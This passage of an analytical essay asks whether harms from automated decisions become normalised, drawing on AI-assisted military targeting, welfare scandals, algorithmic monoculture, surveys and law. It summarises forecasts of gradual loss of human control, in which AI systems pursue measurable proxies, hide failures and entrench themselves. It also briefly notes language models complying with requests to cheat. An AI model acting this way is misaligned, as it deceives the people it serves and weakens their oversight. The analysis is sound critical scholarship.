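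A pilot who bombs an arms factory, knowing that some people living nearby will die, may meet these conditions. A pilot who bombs the same people to frighten their government into surrendering does not, even if fewer of them die, because his plan depends on their deaths. The philosopher Michael Walzer objected in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that the doctrine requires too little of the first pilot. He thought soldiers must also try to reduce the harm and accept some risk to themselves to do it. A benefits office that says it never intended to send wrong bills would meet the traditional condition about intention but not Walzer's additional ones.

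Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, also from 1977, turned a similar idea into law. Its proportionality rule forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The protocol also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers the proportionality rule binding on every state as customary law.

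The rule sets no numerical limit, and nobody has found an agreed way to weigh civilian deaths against the value of a military target. Armed forces have sometimes set their own thresholds. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported that year that the commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that he had approved them all.

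This kind of threshold determines who decides whether to strike. Staying under it doesn't make a strike lawful, since killing even one civilian is excessive if the target has no military value. But officers may start to treat the number as an allowance. A limit per strike also doesn't limit the total. If each strike may endanger 20 civilians, 50 strikes may endanger 1,000 and 500 may endanger 10,000 without any officer breaking the rule. Software that finds targets faster can therefore increase civilian deaths even if no one becomes more tolerant of them.

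Stricter military rules can reduce civilian deaths. In July 2009 the commander of international forces in Afghanistan, Stanley McChrystal, restricted air strikes on homes because civilian deaths were turning Afghans against his troops. The UN mission in Afghanistan counted 596 civilians killed by international and government forces that year, 28 per cent fewer than in 2008, although the war was intensifying. Earlier restrictions may have caused part of the fall.

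### Software that suggests targets

In Gaza, Israel's military loosened its limits on risk to civilians while using software to find targets. According to *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, a New York Times investigation by Kingsley and colleagues (2024), an order on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack on Israel, let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives per strike. In earlier conflicts the limit had rarely reached ten. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its strikes complied with the law. It tightened some of the rules again from November.

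Six Israeli intelligence officers told Yuval Abraham, for *‘Lavender’* (2024) in +972 Magazine, that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army used it widely even though a check of a sample had found about one in ten wrongly marked. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. If this is accurate, Lavender made automated decisions in the sense used here, because the humans almost always followed it. The military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine every target independently.

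Israel's use of software to help find targets is well established, and so is the change in the threshold. How carefully people checked the software's suggestions is still disputed, and nobody outside the military can separate the deaths the software caused from those the looser rules would have caused anyway. A single order loosened the rules after an attack that killed about 1,200 people, so the change was not a case of gradual normalisation.

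The United States used similar technology in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, a system made by the American software company Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

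Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault in the strike, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know whether Claude had any role in it, according to The Next Web.

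If the cause was outdated intelligence, the proportionality rule may have offered the children no protection. An officer who believes a building is an empty barracks expects no civilian deaths there, so the strike looks proportionate and falls below any casualty threshold. The duty to verify the target matters much more in such a case, but it is also the hardest duty to fulfil at a pace of one target every 86 seconds, unless a great many people share the work or did it beforehand.

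It would be wrong to say that the US military has accepted deaths like those in Minab, because officials who tell reporters about ignored warnings evidently think that something went wrong. Publishing the findings and changing how staff check old intelligence would be better evidence that the military does not accept such deaths than anything now public.

### Why some harms took longer to reduce

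| | Traffic | Work | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical victims | Pedestrians, many of them children | Manual workers | Civilians, often in another country |
| Visibility | High | Low, except in disasters | Low for the attacker's public |
| Who paid at first | Victims, and drivers who lost in court | Workers and their families | Mostly the victims |
| Time to a major reform | 43 years, from the Cincinnati vote to the 1966 laws | 21 years, from the first railway statistics to New York's law | 32 years, from the firebombing of Tokyo to Additional Protocol I |

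The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. Workplace reform would look much slower if it were counted from the first factories instead of the first railway statistics.

Visibility helped most when many people died at once. In 1907 an explosion in a coal mine at Monongah, West Virginia, killed at least 362 men and boys, and Congress created a federal Bureau of Mines three years later. Yet explosions caused only 911 of the 2,534 deaths in soft-coal mines that year, according to the CDC. The rest came from accidents that attracted less attention. Wrong bills and wrongful refusals resemble those accidents because they affect people one at a time. But visibility was not enough by itself. In the 1920s everyone could see that cars were killing children, and the car industry still managed to shift the blame.

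The victims' allies mattered as well. Compensation laws passed because workers, employers and insurers all expected to gain from them, and employers particularly liked the predictable costs. Pedestrians had no organisation as rich as the car industry. Some of them tried to popularise the insult "jay driver", but it never caught on. An Iranian parent has even less influence over the US government. People who claim benefits can at least vote, and can sometimes win in court, as the victims of Robodebt did.

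The comparison has several weaknesses. These cases were chosen because the harm lasted for decades, so they can't show how often a new technology's harms last that long. The traffic and work examples are both American, and other countries made different choices. Armies also use force on purpose, whereas a benefits office could do its whole job without hurting anyone.

Software can be changed faster than older machinery. Replacing every car without a seat belt took many years, but a company can send a correction, or a new fault, to all its driverless cars in a day. The company still has to know about a harm to correct it. A death on the road or in a factory leaves a body and is usually recorded, but many lesser injuries went unreported until compensation laws gave workers a reason to report them.

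## Trends over time: adoption, opinion, complaints and law

In 1910 most Americans objected to fast cars on city streets, and twenty years later many had got used to them. If people are getting used to harm from automated decisions in the same way, they should object less to a given harm as the software spreads. Two well-known forecasts about AI describe a similar, gradual loss of control, but neither depends on people ceasing to object.

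### Two forecasts of gradual failure

In his March 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes what might happen if people fail to build AI that tries to do what they intend. The first half is a five-step argument about measurable goals.

1. Organisations find it easier to pursue a goal they can measure quickly, such as fewer reported crimes, than one they can't, such as fewer crimes.
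2. Machine learning widens this gap, because a program can try a huge number of strategies and keep whichever ones raise the score.
3. The measures then come apart from what people wanted. A police force might reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding its failures.
4. People repair the measures for a while. Eventually the job becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so they hand it to software that also pursues something measurable.
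5. Large-scale reform fails, because millions of automated systems work against it and any country that slows down falls behind its rivals.

Christiano expects many people to sense vaguely that something has gone wrong, and some to campaign for poorly aimed reforms. He expects experts to disagree about whether things are bad at all, since people really would be getting richer for a time. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, he said that people would eventually be unable to undo such changes, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, by then mostly machines, would oppose reversing them.

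The first three steps apply Goodhart's law, and they already fit cases such as Meta's deletion of the scam ads that Japanese regulators were likely to find. The last two are much more speculative. People usually notice when a new tool gives them absurd results. When the mathematician George Dantzig used an early optimisation program to plan his own diet, it recommended 500 gallons of vinegar, and he noticed the mistake immediately. But the diet was for Dantzig himself, whereas the managers of a benefits office don't receive the wrong bills it sends.

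In the comments on Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman objected that the slow failure would be unstable. He argued that people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to build better AI and to reverse harms such as Facebook's manipulation of users for clicks. In his view, if they had already lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose nearly all control. Christiano had written earlier in the discussion that he expected people to avoid catastrophe and that the slow phase could be quite brief.

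In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that large institutions serve people partly because people control them deliberately, through voting and consumer choice, and partly because economies and governments need people to do the work. A benefits office needs clerks, for example, and clerks can refuse to send bills they know to be wrong. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, institutions need people less, and both kinds of influence weaken. Where an institution already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue it more effectively than staff did. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

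The experiment in which language models obeyed requests to cheat more often than people did supports one small part of this argument. The conclusion that all of humanity loses control is harder to defend. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes from August 2025, points out that people would still own the companies and could tax whatever the machines earned. Truthful AI systems could also warn political leaders who were about to lose power. The notes conclude that power would more likely end up with a few people. This is a good reply to the claim about humanity as a whole, but a welfare claimant would be no better off if a few other people kept control.

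Another argument in the notes is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. That is true, but time alone may not be enough. Robodebt continued for 35 months after the press exposed it.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that forecasts of this kind include feedback that makes the problem worse but almost none that limits it. New technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. He also expects countries to diverge because their laws and institutions differ. His examples are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works, and he acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived.

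These accounts make different predictions about what should happen as automation spreads.

| Account | Objections to a given harm | What follows when people object |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Fall | Little, because few people still want a change |
| Christiano | Continue, but are often vague | Repairs work at first, then increasingly fail |
| Kulveit and colleagues | May continue | Institutions respond less as they need fewer people |
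| Jedlička | Rise, more in some countries than others | Some operators and governments change course |

The number of objections could therefore be evidence against normalisation without being evidence against either forecast. Testing the forecasts would require data on how often and how quickly objections lead to a correction. The welfare scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan all ended in a correction, but three cases that finished by 2019 can't show a trend.

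### When every employer uses the same program

The spread of automation can also change the harm. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20 per cent of qualified applicants, and every qualified applicant applies to all ten. If the employers make their errors independently, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all use the same program and give it the same information, the chance is 20 per cent.

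| | Ten independent programs | Ten copies of one program |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrongful rejections per applicant | 2 | 2 |
| Applicants with no wrongful rejections | 11% | 80% |
| Applicants wrongly rejected by all ten | 0.00001% | 20% |

Each employer's error rate is the same in both columns, so an auditor who examined the employers one at a time would see no difference. Most applicants are better off with the shared program because it never wrongly rejects them. The other fifth receive all the wrongful rejections and can't get a job anywhere.

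Researchers call the use of one algorithm across a whole field "algorithmic monoculture". *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes Creel and Hellman's argument that excluding the same people everywhere is unfair to them even if the algorithm is accurate overall. Being rejected by every employer, rather than just one, may close off a career.

Independent human review can help applicants far more than its effect at any one employer suggests. If ten employers use the same software and a recruiter at each reverses one wrongful rejection in five, each employer's error rate falls only from 20 to 16 per cent. But the share of applicants whom all ten wrongly reject falls from 20 to about 2 per cent, because an applicant needs only one recruiter to notice the mistake. This assumes that the recruiters judge independently. If they all defer to the software on the same difficult cases, as automation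 bias might lead them to do, much of the benefit disappears.

A shared program can also lead to worse hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that monoculture, where employers rely on the same algorithm, carries risks even when nothing unexpected happens to the algorithm. In an invented example, two employers choose in random order and each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good. A program ranks her first 50 per cent of the time, second 25 per cent and third 25 per cent. A human recruiter is slightly less accurate and ranks her first 45 per cent of the time, second 27.5 per cent and third 27.5 per cent.

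If both employers use the program, they hire the first and second names on the same list, so one of them gets the good applicant 75 per cent of the time. If each uses its own recruiter, the first employer hires her 45 per cent of the time. When it doesn't, the second employer's recruiter makes a new choice between her and the one remaining rival, and picks her 58.75 per cent of the time. One of them therefore gets her about 77 per cent of the time (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.5875). Yet each employer would improve its own chances by switching to the program, whatever the other did, even though they hire slightly worse overall when both use it.

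Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture raises the risk of systematic exclusion. They also point out that everyone could share one "ensemble" that combines many algorithms and performs at least as well as the separate ones. In the ten-employer example, if the original programs' errors were independent, a shared program that rejected an applicant only when at least six of the ten originals did would wrongly reject 0.6 per cent of qualified people. All ten employers would reject those people, so systematic exclusion would be more common than with ten separate programs. But there would be about 97 per cent fewer wrongful rejections overall, which most applicants would surely prefer.

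The danger therefore comes from copying one program's mistakes, which sharing software doesn't always do. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) tested this on datasets used in fairness research. When systems shared training data, they reliably failed the same people more often. When they instead shared a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, the results depended on how developers had adapted it. The effects were generally stronger for individuals than for groups, so comparing results for men and women could miss a man whom every program rejected because of his unusual career.

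Shared vendors are already common. *Algorithmic Pluralism* reports that more than 60 per cent of Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used the same résumé-screening service. Customers of one service may still set different criteria or use different models, so these figures don't measure how many people they all reject. An applicant rejected by ten companies has no obvious reason to suspect a common cause and is unlikely to discover one, so if she doesn't complain, that would reflect ignorance rather than acceptance.

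### Adoption and public opinion

Use of AI has grown quickly. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used it in the previous two weeks. The share that reported using it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 9 per cent by mid-2025. In late 2025 the bureau began asking about use in any business function, which raised the figure, so later figures aren't comparable with earlier ones. The Government Accountability Office counted 571 uses of AI at 11 federal agencies in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Neither series separates decisions about people from uses such as drafting emails.

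The best-known repeated survey, by the Pew Research Center, suggests that concern grew along with use. It asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37 per cent in 2021, 52 per cent in 2023 and 50 per cent in 2025. Most of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Concern then stayed level while business use more than doubled, although it should have started to fall if familiarity were making people comfortable.

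Surveys outside the United States show similar trends. Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, found that people in 17 countries became less trusting of AI and more worried about it between 2022 and 2024. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked what would make people more comfortable with AI. The share who chose laws and regulation rose from 62 per cent in 2022–23 to 72 per cent in 2024–25.

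All these questions are about AI in general. A person may worry about losing her job or about fake videos, and have no opinion on the software that checks benefit claims. The surveys are fairly good evidence that the public hasn't become relaxed about AI, but weak evidence of how people view any particular harm.

A survey of specific uses gives some support to the opposite view. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) showed each of 589 Americans 12 uses from a list of 100 and asked, "How acceptable or unacceptable do you find the AI-related action", on a scale from 1 to 7. People with more experience of AI found its uses more acceptable. The correlation was 0.22, so experience accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation between people. For uses by organisations, which people often can't avoid, the typical correlation between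 finding a use acceptable and having experience of that use was 0.21.

The more familiar uses on the list also tended to be more accepted, with correlations of around 0.7. Eriksson and colleagues suggest a feedback loop, in which acceptable uses spread and people accept them more after experiencing them. But they surveyed everyone only once, so the correlations could have other causes. People who already like AI probably use it more, and companies may start with the uses that nobody minds, such as summarising meetings. Interviewing the same workers before and after their employer introduced a system would help to separate these explanations.

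Even if experience increases acceptance, it may do so by changing people's beliefs about the harm. Participants with more experience saw more benefit and less risk, and differences in perceptions like these accounted for about 44 per cent of the link between experience and acceptance. A claimant who comes to believe that one bill in 100 is wrong, when the real figure is one in ten, may accept the software without accepting how often it is wrong, and could change her mind if she learned the true rate.

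Participants in the same survey rated organisational uses as less acceptable when they thought those uses made it harder to hold anyone responsible. In the statistical model, a use that everyone saw this way would score about one point lower on the seven-point scale than an otherwise similar use that nobody saw this way.

### Incidents and complaints

Reported incidents also rose by 56 per cent, from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index, which draws on the AI Incident Database. If the use of AI doubled in that time, incidents per use fell by 22 per cent, so the count can't show whether AI became more dangerous. It also counts a scheme that sends false debts to 400,000 people as one incident, the same as a single car crash, and includes deepfakes and other harms that don't involve automated decisions.

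The bias in such a database matters less for measuring acceptance than for measuring harm. The database includes an incident only if someone thinks it worth reporting. If journalists and volunteers had come to see these harms as normal, they would probably have submitted fewer of them. The rise in reported incidents is therefore some evidence that this small and unusually attentive group still objects.

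Complaints by affected people are more informative, especially when the number of unfavourable decisions is known. The appeal rate in Medicare Advantage is one of the few series of this kind. By KFF's count, patients and doctors appealed 7.5 per cent of refused requests in 2019 and nearly 12 per cent in 2023, while insurers were introducing more software. This rise is the opposite of what normalisation would produce, although most refusals still went unchallenged. Publicity about successful appeals may have encouraged more people to appeal, or insurers may have refused stronger cases.

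People may not complain about a harm for several reasons. Suppose 1,000 people receive wrong bills from the benefits office and 900 don't complain. Perhaps 400 don't realise the bill is wrong, 300 know but think a complaint would be useless, and 200 think occasional errors are acceptable if payments are quick. Only those 200 have accepted the harm, so counting all 900 would overestimate acceptance more than fourfold. The office could estimate the size of the first group by sending everyone the calculation behind their bill, and the size of the second by making appeals free and easy.

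A fall in complaints can be misleading if people lack adequate tools for reporting, as the European Commission found was the case at Meta. A small number of complaints can also have a large effect. According to the National Law Review, 171 people complained in the case that ended in the Dutch fine against Uber.

### Where the law is tightening and where it is waiting

European law restricted automated decisions long before most organisations could make them. A 1995 directive gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by computer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, continues that right for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing credit. An operator can rely on a few exceptions, including a person's explicit consent, but must then provide safeguards such as human intervention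 and a way to contest the decision. The National Law Review warns that routinely approving the software's recommendation is unlikely to count as human intervention.

Courts and regulators have recently applied this rule more strictly, while legislators in several places have postponed or relaxed newer ones.

| Place | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR | The 2023 SCHUFA ruling treated a credit score as a decision, and regulators fined Uber in 2026 | Tighter |
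| EU, AI Act | Duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027, not August 2026 | Delayed |
| United Kingdom | A 2025 act allows most fully automated decisions if the operator provides safeguards | Looser |
| California | Insurers may not let software alone refuse care as medically unnecessary, and wider rules on automated decisions apply from 2027 | Tighter, but narrower than first proposed |
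| Illinois | Since January 2026, employers may not use AI that discriminates against workers | Tighter |
| Colorado | The legislature passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, then postponed it in 2025 | Delayed |
| Australia | In 2024 the High Court upheld liability for removing safeguards | Tighter |

British law used to forbid fully automated decisions with serious effects unless an exception applied. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits them, though it keeps tighter limits on those that rely on sensitive information such as health records. People must still be able to learn about the decision, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. How much protection they lose will depend on how well those safeguards work.

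The delay to the EU's AI Act affects several kinds of systems, including those that screen job applicants or decide who gets public benefits. Under the act, the person who oversees such a system must be able to understand its output and overrule it. EU officials justified the delay by saying that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, and businesses had also pressed for simpler rules. An applicant whom software wrongly rejects in 2027 will have less protection than legislators originally promised. But legislators kept the oversight requirement, which suggests they haven't accepted the harm.

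Australian law has developed through the courts. Mondaq's *When Systems Decide* describes *Productivity Partners v ACCC*, a case about a training college that removed checks from its enrolment process. Those checks had reduced the risk that unsuitable students would take on large debts for courses that didn't benefit them. The High Court upheld a finding that the college had acted unconscionably. It was enough that its managers had removed the safeguards when the harm was foreseeable, without proof that they intended it.

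The college's enrolment process wasn't an AI system, but Mondaq argues that the same reasoning could cover software that sets prices, collects debts or decides who is eligible for a service. If courts agree, the ruling would be especially useful in cases of collateral harm. Operators rarely intend to send wrong bills, so a law that requires proof of intent would miss most cases. An operator that cancels its error checks to save money would be much easier to hold liable under the ruling. In another Australian case, a court found that the lender Money3 had failed to verify some borrowers' living expenses properly, even though it had their bank records. Mondaq concludes that a lender can't substitute an internal benchmark for checking the individual customer.

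Older rights have become stronger where courts and regulators enforce them, while several newer laws have arrived late or in weaker form, so these changes don't form a single trend. Lobbying or competition with other countries can also delay a law, so a delay is poor evidence that the public cares less.

### Whether campaigning has reduced the harm

Campaigners, journalists and researchers have spent more than a decade trying to make algorithms fairer. Narayanan argues that their efforts have been "only minimally effective" at preventing harm. He found few cases where treating the problem as discrimination led to an adequate remedy, and he groups the other cases by three underlying causes.

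A biased result may be a symptom of a broken institution. Many employers use software to score video interviews, and its makers advertise that it has passed audits for bias. But as far as Narayanan knows, none of them has let independent researchers check whether the scores predict how well people do the job. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of an applicant's video, one program scored the same performance much higher. A program that did this equally to every group could still pass a bias audit.

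Another cause is the lack of explanations and appeals. Operators have been more willing to correct a statistical gap than to pay people to hear individual cases, because saving that money is a large part of why they automate. The last cause is political disagreement. A 2016 investigation found that white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in areas where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency. Narayanan thinks only democratic debate can settle how far a company should go to offset inequalities it didn't create.

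His argument has limits, some of which he points out himself. Amazon abandoned a biased hiring program, Facebook changed how it targeted ads, and British police altered a tool that flagged too many people from poor areas. He credits public scrutiny and legal pressure for these changes. The correction of the US health algorithm is another success, potentially affecting millions of patients. A list of well-known scandals also leaves out the harms the movement prevented. If a bank drops a biased lending program during testing because its lawyers have read about earlier cases, the public may never hear of it.

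Narayanan writes that in the mid-to-late 2010s, the idea that an algorithm could be biased went from a fringe view to something close to a consensus. People were becoming less willing to treat a computer's decision as neutral, although in his view the decisions themselves improved very little during those years.
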